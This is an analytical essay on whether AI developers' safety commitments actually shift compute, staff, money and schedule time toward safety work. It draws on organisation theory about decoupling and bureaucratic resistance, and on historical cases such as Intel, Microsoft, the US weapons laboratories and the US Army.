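# Do AI developers' safety commitments change where their resources go?

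## What a safety commitment promises and how resources are counted

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, fund or refrain from something for the sake of safety. "Safety" covers research into making models behave as their makers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and the security of the models themselves. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make such commitments. Some promise a specific amount of computing power for safety research. Others promise to test models before release, to give outside inspectors access, or simply to put safety first.

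Most safety commitments take resources to keep. A chip that is running a safety experiment cannot train the next product at the same time, so it makes sense to ask whether a developer's resourcing changes after it makes a commitment. Resourcing here means the computing power, staff, money, management attention and schedule time that an activity actually receives.

Outsiders struggle to answer that question because the developers hold nearly all the records and have reasons to guard them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes figures that companies could track as AI takes over parts of AI research, and rates how sensitive each one is. It rates a breakdown of computing use as highly sensitive, since rivals could learn from it how much capacity a company has and how productively the company uses that capacity. In 2024, many leading developers stopped publishing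 even the amount of computing power they used for pre-training, the first stage of building a model. Publication would only partly solve the problem, because outsiders would have trouble checking the numbers a company reported about itself. Anthropic's own 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, starts from the premise that the public cannot currently see what goes on inside such companies.

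### Four kinds of commitment

A promise is easiest to check when it specifies a quantity. To keep one, a developer has to move a definite number of chip-hours, dollars or posts to safety work by a definite date. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the new team never received that allocation. The base of a percentage also matters, because a percentage of the chips a company owns today is a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more.

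A developer can also promise to follow a procedure. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Keeping this promise takes very little computing power, but it takes staff time to host the evaluators, build their access and, for managers, respond to some of what they find. The company can take those hours from people who already work on safety, so the promise doesn't necessarily increase its total safety effort.

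Conditions have the form "we will not train or release this model unless...". They appear mostly in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, as Chan and colleagues describe it, recommends high security measures for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Until a model reaches the capability threshold, the developer needs to spend little beyond testing for that capability. After that, it must pay for the safeguard or accept a delay. A developer can therefore fully keep such a condition while its safety spending stays flat for several years. The think tank IFP has proposed a similar if-then policy that is tied more directly to resources. Once AI systems exceed a threshold in automating AI research, incentives would push companies to move resources from that research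 to other uses.

The loosest kind of commitment is a general priority. According to the investment research site Contrary Research, Anthropic presents itself as a company with a particular focus on safety. This implies no particular budget. At most, it implies that when safety and other work compete for the same chips or time, safety should get them more often than it otherwise would. Outsiders rarely see those decisions being made.

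### Five resources, and what each measures badly

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, study and run AI models, and it probably has the best records of the five. Chan and colleagues expect that developers already track it meticulously, because they need to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. The usual unit is the chip-hour. Turning raw logs into a figure for safety takes several more steps, which *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lays out as part of a plan for slowing AI development. A company would log each job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code and data it used. It would convert the hours of different chips into equivalents of one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research, which aims to make models more able, and other uses. The company would also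 estimate how much hardware sat idle.

Even a perfect log of compute would miss part of the safety effort. Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Efficiency gains cause a different error, because a team that finds a way to run the same experiments on half the chips uses less compute for the same work.

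Staff numbers are easier to get, since outsiders can piece together some of them from LinkedIn, but they are cruder. Ten new graduates count the same as ten senior scientists, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want seniority recorded and the total split by team. Because that split follows the organisation chart, a safety researcher who spends half the week preparing a product for launch still counts in full as safety staff. Chan and colleagues also propose time-tracking software, which would be more accurate, but they concede that hours are little guide to the quality of the output and that the software misses thinking done away from the screen. Researchers in this field can also run few experiments without chips, so a team can gain people and lose the ability to do its work in the same year.

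Money puts salaries, chips and grants into a single unit, but it is a poor measure because prices change. A fixed budget buys more chip-hours when chips get cheaper, and a rising one may buy no more than before. Published sums can also be a poor guide to total spending. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The grant is 0.015% of that, but it doesn't represent OpenAI's total effort, since the company also runs alignment research in-house. The in-house budget, which would settle how much OpenAI spends on alignment, isn't public.

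Management attention has no natural unit. One can count meetings, reporting lines or required signatures, but all of them can be mere formalities. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval of what AI systems do may be perfunctory in the same way. For major decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams, they suggest asking staff whether an AI tool had flagged a risk that changed the outcome. Asking the same question about the safety team would measure management attention better than counting meetings. The answers would also reveal how the company makes its decisions, so few developers are likely to publish them.

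Schedule time means the days or weeks that a developer allows for safety work before it trains or releases a model. Outsiders can see the release date but usually not the date the company first planned, and they need both to measure a delay. A late release may be due to a safety test, a shortage of chips or a weak product, and a company has some incentive to name the most flattering cause. Testing that runs alongside other preparations can be thorough without delaying the release.

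### Levels, shares and labels

Even if an outsider obtains a good figure for safety compute, its meaning depends on what it is compared with. The level is the absolute amount. The safety share is that amount divided by a stated total, and the choice of total (all compute or only research compute, for example) can change the result considerably. If a hypothetical laboratory uses 800 units of research compute a year, 40 of them on safety, its level is 40 units and its safety share of research compute is 5%.

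| What the laboratory does | Research compute | Reported as safety | Safety share | Safety work gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 40 | 5% | – |
| Renames 40 units of reliability work as safety | 800 | 80 | 10% | 0 |
| Moves 40 units from capability research to safety | 800 | 80 | 10% | 40 |
| Triples research compute, doubles safety compute | 2,400 | 80 | 3.3% | 40 |

If the laboratory relabels its reliability work as safety, the safety share doubles even though no resources have moved. If the laboratory instead grows from 800 to 2,400 units, safety compute rises from 40 to 80 units, but its share falls from 5% to 3.3%, because compute for everything else rises from 760 to 2,320 units. Keeping the share at 5% would have required 120 units. Growth on that scale is realistic. The $50 billion that OpenAI's president spoke of is, according to Epoch AI, triple what the company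 spent on compute in 2025. Growth also reduces the share secured by a promise with a fixed base. If the laboratory had pledged 20% of its original 800 units, those 160 units would be 6.7% of the new total.

Whether the level or the share matters more depends on how one thinks safety research works. If it has a roughly fixed set of problems to solve, the level is the better guide, and the growing laboratory has made progress. If every gain in capability creates new problems, safety work has to keep pace with capability research, and the share is more informative. I don't think the accounting can show which view is right.

 

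The two middle rows of the table are hard to interpret because relabelling and reallocation produce identical published figures. Reallocation moves resources from one use to another, while relabelling changes only the category they are counted under. Relabelling need not be dishonest, because some work is dual-purpose, advancing both safety and capability, and classifying it is a matter of judgement. Reliability work, which makes a model's answers more consistent, is a typical example. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic used a milder version of that rule, counting work that served both aims equally as capability work. By that count, about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September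 2026).

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a strict definition because it has to work even when companies reframe their activities to escape it. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. A strict count understates safety effort and misses a real shift towards dual-purpose safety work. That seems acceptable where the aim is to catch relabelling, provided the rule stays the same from one report to the next.

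Describing the work helps more than refining the definition. Dean and Larsen would have each company describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Someone reading these descriptions would have a fair chance of noticing that the invented laboratory had relabeled last year's reliability work as new safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also argues for third-party auditors, whose checks would let a company credibly show where its compute goes.

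Resources taken from capability research do not all go to safety, either. In a companion post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a made-up disclosure of compute use before and after a deliberate shift. Capability work, including customer traffic later used for training, falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7 to research outside capabilities. A company could therefore truthfully announce a deep cut in capability research while using most of the freed compute to serve customers.

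The safety share of publications can mislead, as the safety share of compute can. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that the safety share of Anthropic's publications fell steadily, but notes that the safety share of the underlying work may not have changed, because the company's capability researchers may have begun to publish more.

Some safety resources are one-off, such as a grant or a burst of testing before a launch, while others last, such as a permanent team or a standing allocation of chips. A single week's figure cannot distinguish the two. A large training run that week would also lower the safety share, even if safety researchers kept all their chips. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, which would at least show whether a rise persists.

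Additionality is the difference between the resources a developer provides under a commitment and what it would have provided without one. Suppose the invented laboratory promises to double its safety compute and does so, from 40 units to 80. If customer demand for more tests would have raised safety compute to 70 units anyway, the promise accounts for only 10 of the 40 added units. Alternatively, a laboratory short of cash might have cut safety compute from 40 units to 20. If a promise keeps it at 40, the additionality is 20 units, even though the published figure does not change. One can only estimate what would have happened without the promise, using plans that predate it or similar developers that made none, and this estimate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation.

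### What can become of a commitment

A commitment is kept if the developer did what its words require, even if it would have done the same without the commitment. It is partly kept if, for example, the developer delivers 100 of 160 promised units, delivers all of them two years late, or runs a promised test before one release but not the next. It is relabelled if the developer meets the stated figure by changing what it counts as safety.

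A developer can also withdraw a commitment, either by announcing it or by quietly editing a policy document. Conditional commitments are especially vulnerable because they require few resources until a model approaches the threshold, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from rewriting them. Withdrawing one before a model reaches the threshold breaks no rule in the document, but the promised change in resources never happens.

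Many commitments will be impossible to judge. These are mostly general priorities, since hardly any budget would contradict them. A commitment to a precise quantity can also be impossible to judge if the developer never publishes the total it is measured against or never reports what it spent. Missing figures are not grounds for recording a promise as either kept or broken.

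## Why declared priorities and budgets come apart

A company can make a safety commitment in good faith and still barely change where its resources go. Organisation theorists have studied this pattern for half a century, mostly in schools, hospitals, charities and town councils. They call it decoupling, meaning a lasting gap between what an organisation formally declares and what it does. They disagree about the cause, though none of their explanations requires leaders to be lying. The disagreement matters because each explanation implies a gap under different conditions.

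### Structure adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's day-to-day work from its formal structure, meaning its official departments, posts and programmes and the goals and policies that link them. They argued that organisations build this structure partly to coordinate their work, as most theorists then assumed, and partly because laws, professions and public opinion demand it. Having the expected departments makes an organisation look responsible, which helps it borrow, recruit and survive, whether or not the departments improve its output. Workplace safety is one of their examples. Once the public expected safety rules and departments, organisations needed them to avoid charges of negligence, and a No Smoking sign helped with that even if nobody enforced it.

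The gap arises because the structure that outsiders expect often gets in the way of efficient work. General rules fit particular jobs badly, and different outside groups have conflicting expectations. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually keep the structure, let the work follow practical needs, and avoid comparing the two. This is easier than refusing to adopt the structure, which would lose them support, or admitting that it has little to do with the work, which would destroy the legitimacy they were trying to gain. Managers delegate to professionals and trust them, state goals vaguely, and stop collecting data on results. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is less trouble than inspecting the work.

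This arrangement is stable only where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a car maker cannot drift far from what it claims to produce. Meyer and Rowan put research and development units at the other extreme, with schools and government bureaucracies, where results are hardest to judge. An AI developer produces both kinds of output. Customers can tell within days whether a new model writes better code, but hardly anyone can tell whether a year of safety research has made some future model less dangerous. If the theory is right, the gap between declared priorities and budgets should be wider for safety than for products, and widest for commitments that name no quantity. Meyer and Rowan also observed that the right label can by itself win support for an activity, which is a reason to expect relabelling.

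Their paper offers propositions and illustrations but does not test them. Later researchers tested the idea in the field. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, for example, found that some large US companies adopted share buyback programmes and then did not carry them out. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) examined whether managers create such gaps between policy and practice on purpose. Drawing on 359 interviews at 17 multinationals, they found both deliberate and unplanned gaps. Managers tended to create gaps deliberately when they knew much more than the outsiders pressing them. Unplanned gaps arose when outside groups wanted different things and managers disagreed about how to respond. AI developers meet both conditions, since they hold nearly all the records and face investors, customers, governments and their own researchers, who want different things.

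### A funded team that does not reduce risk

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and does more damage than the gap between policy and practice. Organisations now face growing pressure to be accountable and transparent, which pushes them to do what their policies say. But an organisation can follow its policy and still find that the practice contributes little to its goal.

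*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) attributes the two gaps to different causes. A gap between policy and practice appears when an organisation lacks the will or the capacity to carry out its policy. Capacity is easy to overlook for AI developers. A company may intend to give its safety team more chips but have none free, or have the chips but too few researchers to use them. A gap between means and ends can appear even without such a shortage, in any organisation where a practice has become routine but its link to the organisation's main goal is weak or nobody can trace it. The paper gives recycling schemes and corporate political committees as examples.

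Suppose a developer promises a safety team of 50 people and 5% of its research compute, and delivers both. The team tests every new model for dangerous abilities and writes a report, but it could still fail to reduce harm. It may test what is easy to score, such as answers to biology exam questions, while most of the danger lies in what the model can do over several days with access to tools. The report may go to a manager who has no power to change the launch date. Or the team may make the model more reliable, so that customers trust it with more work. If the rate of harmful errors per task halves and usage triples, the number of harmful errors rises by 50%. In each case, an auditor would find that the developer had kept its commitment, because the staff exist and the compute was used as promised.

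Bromley and Powell trace the problem to activities whose effect on the goal is unclear. Organisations that try to monitor and evaluate these activities build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their core goals. For a safety team, that would mean researchers spending their weeks logging, classifying and documenting. The same gap can arise in ordinary research and development, where *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review, notes that a company can faithfully implement its policy and still miss the policy's goals. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) asks researchers who study corporate responsibility to examine how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out.

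Figures for compute, staff and money can therefore show whether a developer carried out its policy, but they are weak evidence of whether the policy reduced risk. Better figures might even make matters worse in one respect, because a developer that must show every quarter that 5% of its resources went to safety has a reason to fill that share with work that is easy to count. Resources are closer to a precondition for safety than to a measure of it, though this isn't a reason to stop counting them.

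### Talk that makes the opposite easier

On Meyer and Rowan's account, an outsider can learn little from a declaration about the work behind it. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson (1986) suggested that a declaration can make it easier for an organisation to do the opposite. He started from organisations that depend on groups with incompatible demands. Such an organisation cannot easily make a different product for each group, but it can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides, and a third with what it does. Brunsson called this hypocrisy, by which he meant a property of organisations that can arise even if every member is consistent.

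His main example is a Swedish town he called Runtown. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments and put a new school first. They campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election they drew up a new list that ranked the school next to last, and a month later they passed a budget that left it out. In the following year the town carried out just one of its investment projects, a new town hall. The town had money for only one large project, but in less than a year its politicians had supported many others in speeches or decisions.

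Brunsson thought that an organisation can act in one direction more easily when it professes the opposite ideology, because its words placate the group that its actions disappoint. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* uses the term "reverse coupling" for a related pattern, in which an organisation's actions compensate for its managers' ambitious talk by counteracting it. An AI developer doing something similar would publish a cautious policy to satisfy governments and worried staff, and ship on schedule to satisfy investors. On this view, we would expect the company to make its strongest safety statements just before its boldest launches.

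Even if that pattern appeared, it would be hard to interpret. A developer close to finishing a much more capable model has more reason both to spend on capability research and to warn about the risks, so its spending and its warnings could rise together without either compensating for the other. Critics' reactions would be better evidence. If Brunsson is right, critics should relax after a strong statement.

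He also thought that a formal decision reliably leads to action when the action is simple and easy to control, such as paying out money. When an action is complicated and needs many people's cooperation, the people who do the work usually choose a course first and then get a decision that approves it. If leaders do announce a complicated action in advance, it may be that nobody much wants it to happen. This suggests that AI developers are more likely to deliver a promised grant to outside researchers than a promised transfer of chips between teams that have their own deadlines.

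Declared priorities and budgets can diverge more easily when separate departments handle them. Runtown's council debated in public, while the smaller bodies that ran the town met behind closed doors. Some politicians voted for a measure in the closed meeting and against it in the open one. A safety team can serve a similar role to the council, discussing priorities publicly while others make the operating decisions. Brunsson noted that some organisations recruit people because they disagree with the other members, and that internal opponents can easily propose alternatives when nobody expects to implement them.

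### Who decides, and from what starting point

Unlike Brunsson's politicians, who knew what they were doing with the budget, the people who declare a large company's priorities may have little to do with allocating its resources. In *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), Joseph Bower followed a small number of investment projects through a large diversified company. Specialists close to the product noticed a shortfall and drafted a proposal. A middle manager then chose whether to back it, risking his own reputation if he did. Top management rarely rejected the proposals that reached it. It mainly influenced allocation earlier, through the reporting lines, performance measures and rewards that middle managers used to judge which proposals were safe to support.

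If Bower is right, little is likely to change when a chief executive declares safety the top priority but leaves the bonus scheme alone. Middle managers whose promotion depends on launches will keep sponsoring them, even if they have nothing against safety. Any resistance they might put up to a smaller mission is a separate problem.

The best-known case is Intel, which Robert Burgelman described in *Fading Memories* (1994). In the early 1980s Intel's leaders still thought of it as a maker of memory chips. The company assigned factory capacity by a rule that favoured whichever product earned the highest margin per silicon wafer, and microprocessors earned more than memory. Planners who applied the rule month after month moved capacity out of memory. When top management decided in 1985 to leave its original memory business, much of the shift had already taken place. A developer that hands out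 chips by expected revenue, or by improvement in model scores per chip-hour, could run down its safety research in the same way without anyone ever deciding to cut it. (Intel did very well out of the drift. The mechanism explains why actual priorities depart from declared ones, and leaves open which of them is better.)

Bower's and Burgelman's accounts may not fit the largest uses of compute well. Developers reserve hardware months ahead, and a big training run needs so much of it that senior executives presumably make the decision themselves. They could set aside a block of chips for safety in the same meeting. The accounts seem to fit staff time better, along with the many small experiments that no executive hears about.

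Even a determined executive starts from last year's budget. Aaron Wildavsky, in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), argued that the US federal budget was far too complicated for anyone to review as a whole. Officials accepted what each agency already had as its base and argued over small additions. With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster he turned this into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), and tested them on 56 non-defence agencies. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed multiple *b* of last year's money, and Congress grants a fixed fraction *a* of the request:

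this year's budget = *a* × *b* × last year's budget, plus or minus a random disturbance

If the agency asks for 10% more and Congress grants 95% of the request, the budget grows by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). In this formula, an announcement about priorities matters only if it changes the percentage increase the agency requests or the share Congress grants, or causes a one-off jump.

The rule makes it hard to raise safety's share. The laboratory in the earlier example gives safety 40 of its 800 units of research compute. If its research compute grows by 50% a year and every team gets the same percentage increase, safety stays at 5% indefinitely. To reach 10% in three years, managers would have to favour safety conspicuously every year, increasing its compute by about 89% a year, from 40 units to 270, while everything else grew by 47% a year.

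However, Wildavsky's theory works best when budgets are stable, and AI developers' compute budgets are not. OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. No team is already using the new chips, so a fast-growing developer can give safety a larger share of its compute without taking any from other teams. But the new chips may already be committed if the company ordered them for a particular training run.

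### A promise that becomes more expensive

The explanations above all depend on a company having many people, but a company with a single, well-informed decision-maker would still face a commitment problem. When a developer promises compute for future years, it gives up almost nothing that day. When the time comes to deliver, the same chips may be very valuable to a product team. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that looked best when the company made it no longer looks best when it has to act.

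Suppose a developer has promised compute to safety research, but values diverting it to a product at 30 units, after subtracting what it would lose from having less safety research. If outsiders found out, it would lose staff, customers and official goodwill that it values at 100 units. A developer that cares only about these sums breaks the promise if the chance of detection is below 30%, which is the gain divided by the penalty. At 20%, for example, the expected loss is 20 units, less than the gain of 30. At 40%, the expected loss rises to 40 units, so the developer keeps the promise.

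The gain from diverting compute depends on how scarce compute is. If a company gains 30 by diverting 15 units, each unit is worth 2 elsewhere in the company. A unit may well have been worth much less when the company made the promise, and it could become worth more.

| Value of one unit elsewhere | Gain from diverting 15 units | At a 20% chance of detection | At a 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
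| 0.5 | 7.5 | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 30 | Broken | Kept |
| 4 | 60 | Broken | Broken |

In the top row, even weak scrutiny is enough, so the executive who made the promise could sincerely have expected to keep it. The company can still end up in the bottom row without any change in the executive.

Vague wording makes the problem worse because it makes a breach harder to prove. Diverting resources a little at a time has the same effect. Diverting five units would gain only 10, but if outsiders had a 5% chance of noticing, the expected penalty would be 5, so the developer would still benefit.

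Better monitoring alone may not fix the problem, because a developer can also withdraw its promise openly. Suppose the bad publicity from withdrawing would reduce the developer's gain by 25. At a 20% chance of detection, secret diversion is worth 30 − 20 = 10 and open withdrawal is worth 30 − 25 = 5, so the developer diverts in secret. At 40%, secret diversion is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so the developer withdraws openly instead. Safety research loses its 15 units either way. Open withdrawal at least lets outsiders learn the truth, but keeping the chips in safety research would also require withdrawal to do the developer more harm. These figures are invented, and real executives have only a rough idea of how much exposure would hurt them.

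### How a declaration might come to bind

The example treats the chance of detection and the penalty as fixed. On a more hopeful view, making a safety commitment raises both. A company that talks seriously about safety attracts applicants who care about it, and some of them end up in jobs where they can see the compute logs. If the company diverts the chips, they may object, resign or talk to a journalist. The promise also gives critics a standard for judging the company. Giving a safety team 5% of the compute would be unremarkable if the company had not promised it 20%. If these effects raised the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, or the penalty from 100 to 200, the expected penalty would rise from 20 to 40 and the developer would keep its word.

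Meyer and Rowan wrote that displays of commitment in decoupled organisations were not simply empty, because people who publicly support the official structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. In *Talk Action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen treat talk and action as intertwined, and recommend studying how people take up a statement long after it was made. For example, a statement may have no effect for years, until a new manager reads it and takes it literally.

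This support is mostly conceptual, and a promise can also reduce scrutiny. Employees who believed in the promise are the most likely to resign after a breach, and the next breach is harder to detect once they have left. Critics may also be satisfied with the declaration and turn to other companies, which would fit Brunsson's account. The effect of a promise therefore depends largely on whether scrutiny rises or falls after a company makes it.

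Both readings allow for a wide gap shortly after a promise, so how the gap changes over several years is more informative. If declarations bind, resources should catch up with them, especially after complaints, whereas under decoupling the gap should persist or widen. The best natural test is a shortage of compute. A developer bound by its promise should cut safety compute less than it cuts compute for other work that earns no revenue, and less than a similar developer that promised nothing cuts its own safety compute.

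Internal documents would be more conclusive than published figures. A safety commitment has some force if staff cite it in disputes over chips and sometimes win, but probably none if they never cite it or always lose when they do. It would also help to know whether the allocation lasts after the people who first argued for it leave.

When a company edits a published commitment just before acting against it, the edit is ambiguous evidence. It suggests that the commitment constrained the company somewhat, since a company that made the promise only for show would have little reason to rewrite it first. But the constraint was evidently too weak to keep the resources in place.

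## Why organisations resist directives that would shrink their core work

An AI developer that wants to do more for safety can add a safety team or slow its capability research. Adding the team is far easier, even if both options would give safety the same amount of compute. The team does new work, so no manager has to give anything up, and a fast-growing company can supply the team's chips from its next delivery. Slowing capability research means asking people who joined to build the most capable models, some of whom now run the company, to build them later.

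The political scientist James Q. Wilson saw the same pattern in US government agencies. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he wrote that agencies change all the time, but mostly by adding programmes and leaving their core tasks alone. When the State Department had to make its embassies safer, it created a new unit, and its diplomats behaved much as before. Spending can shift away from declared priorities without anyone objecting to those priorities, but an order to do less of the main work meets opposition, usually from senior people.

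### Budgets, territory and mission

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that most organisations try to grow. He said growth gives leaders more power, income and prestige, attracts ambitious recruits, and reduces internal conflict, because some people can rise without others having to fall. When growth stops, promotions become scarce and the most ambitious people leave. Downs also noticed that officials fight hardest over their "heartland", the territory where their bureau alone decides policy.

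William Niskanen modelled the desire for growth in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that senior officials want the largest possible budget, since their salary, reputation and power mostly rise with it. They know what their work costs, but the legislature that pays for it doesn't. They can therefore offer a fixed amount of output for a fixed sum, and the legislature accepts any offer that leaves it no worse off than having no bureau. Suppose the legislature values *Q* units at 100*Q* − *Q*², and each unit costs 60. It would do best with 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200. The bureau instead offers 40 units for 2,400, exactly what they are worth to the legislature, so the extra units use up the 400 it would have gained.

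Few scholars now accept the model in its original form. Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983) pointed out that a legislature can hide how much it would pay and can refuse take-it-or-leave-it offers. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger (1974) argued that managers care about the money left over after paying for the work, because they can spend it as they like, and Niskanen later accepted this view. Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), added that a senior official gains little from a large programme whose money goes straight to contractors, and may prefer to run a small, prestigious office close to ministers. Applied to AI developers, these criticisms suggest that research leaders would care more about the compute they can direct freely than about the company's total spending.

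Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and at the White House, thought that officials care more about what their organisation does than about how much it spends. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he called the dominant group's view of what the organisation's missions and capabilities should be its "essence". For the US Air Force this was flying combat aircraft, and its leaders were less enthusiastic about missiles or transporting Army troops. On Halperin's account, members fight for functions within the essence and are fairly indifferent to the rest. They may even try to get rid of a function that would bring in different people or draw money away, and they often prefer a smaller budget that they control to a larger one with conditions. Wilson agreed that agencies value autonomy highly, and gave the example of J. Edgar Hoover, who for years kept the FBI out of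 drug enforcement even though it would have brought him more agents and money.

Niskanen's officials would therefore welcome a directive that comes with extra money, while Halperin's would take the money and then resist the directive if it changed the dominant group's work.

Organisations can also deal with a demand by taking in the people who make it, which Philip Selznick called co-optation. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, let the region's agricultural colleges run its farm programme and gained local support for its power business in return. But the colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers, pulled the TVA into their quarrels with other federal agencies and helped turn it against public ownership of the land around its reservoirs. The TVA protected its core power business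 by giving way on farming and land. Selznick's study suggests that critics hired by an AI developer will gain real influence, though probably not over the size or date of the next training run.

### Two organisations that resisted

The US laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore existed to design nuclear weapons, and testing was central to that work. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore in the 1980s, described in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) how physicists became full members of the design community by seeing a device through to a test. A test ban threatened these physicists' careers even if the laboratories kept their full budgets.

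In 1963 John F. Kennedy wanted the Senate's consent to a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards, including an aggressive programme of underground tests and well-funded laboratories that could keep their scientists. Kennedy agreed. The treaty ended fallout from US tests, but it hardly reduced the laboratories' work, and well over half of all US tests took place after it.

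Jimmy Carter sought a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories told him in person that they needed tests to keep the existing weapons reliable. Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and two other weapons scientists wrote to tell him the opposite. No treaty followed, though the laboratories were only one of the reasons. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress had imposed a moratorium. When Bill Clinton committed to a permanent ban in 1995, he also promised the laboratories a programme called Stockpile Stewardship, costing about $4.5 billion a year, to maintain the weapons without tests. It included a giant laser at Livermore and some of the fastest computers in the world. The directors gave the ban qualified support, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

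Niskanen's theory explains part of this, since the money clearly helped. But Halperin's better explains the form the money took, because Stockpile Stewardship gave weapons designers difficult, prestigious work that still counted as weapons science. The directors may also have been right about reliability in 1978. The people who depend on an activity often know the most about it, so a president who gets their advice can't easily separate expertise from self-interest.

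The US Army is a harder case for Niskanen. Kennedy wanted it to prepare for counterinsurgency, or war against guerrillas who live among the population. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, assured him that any good soldier could handle guerrillas. Kennedy was also enlarging the Army from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16, so it wasn't defending its budget. Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer, argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that it was defending what he called the Army Concept, an idea of war as large conventional battles, with heavy firepower to keep American casualties low.

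The Army did comply on paper. It enlarged the Special Forces, who were outside its mainstream, and added counterinsurgency to its courses. One officer later recalled an order that every Army school, including the one for cooks and bakers, spend at least 20% of its time on the subject. In Vietnam the Army took over a village defence programme from the CIA and moved many of the programme's teams to border patrol. Andrew Birtle, the Army's own historian of counterinsurgency, disputes much of Krepinevich's account. He points out that the Army wrote a good deal of serious doctrine and faced enemy units too large for village patrols to handle. If Birtle is right, some of what looks like attachment to a mission was a reasonable judgement about the enemy.

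### Two companies that gave way

Intel's exit from memory chips in 1985 shows that an organisation can give up its core work, but also how much of that work can persist. Intel allocated factory capacity by profit margin, which had shifted capacity to microprocessors. But on Burgelman's account, memory still took about a third of research spending in 1984, when it brought in only about 5% of revenue. Many managers believed that Intel learned its manufacturing techniques on memory chips and would fall behind without them. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, wrote in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that he asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that he would get out of memories. Even then, Grove let the manager in charge of memory continue research on a product that he and the manager both knew Intel would not sell.

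Microsoft's core work was adding features to Windows and its other products. In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through its software and angered its customers, Bill Gates told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The Windows division then stopped normal development. About 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws. Microsoft had planned for one month and needed about two, at a cost it put at roughly $100 million. By its own count, the server version of Windows released in 2003 needed 24 serious security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. (The Blaster worm still infected huge numbers of Windows machines that summer.)

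The cases differ in who could judge the results. Intel's losses in memory were in its accounts, and Microsoft's customers could see the worms for themselves, but outsiders had to rely on the laboratories and the Army for much of the evidence. The cases also differ in what the dominant group stood to lose. Intel's engineers could move to microprocessors, and Microsoft's programmers returned to features after two months. Army officers had no comparable alternative, because a career in counterinsurgency made them less likely to command a division. The laboratories accepted a ban only when they, too, had an alternative, which suggests that having one mattered more than whether the organisation was a business or a government body.

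Four cases that writers found striking can't prove any of this, but they give a reason to expect an AI developer to accept a delay of a few months after an embarrassing incident much more readily than a permanent cut in capability research's share of compute. Such a cut might become easier if capability researchers could move to safety work they found as interesting, with the same status.

### The argument that safety needs the lead

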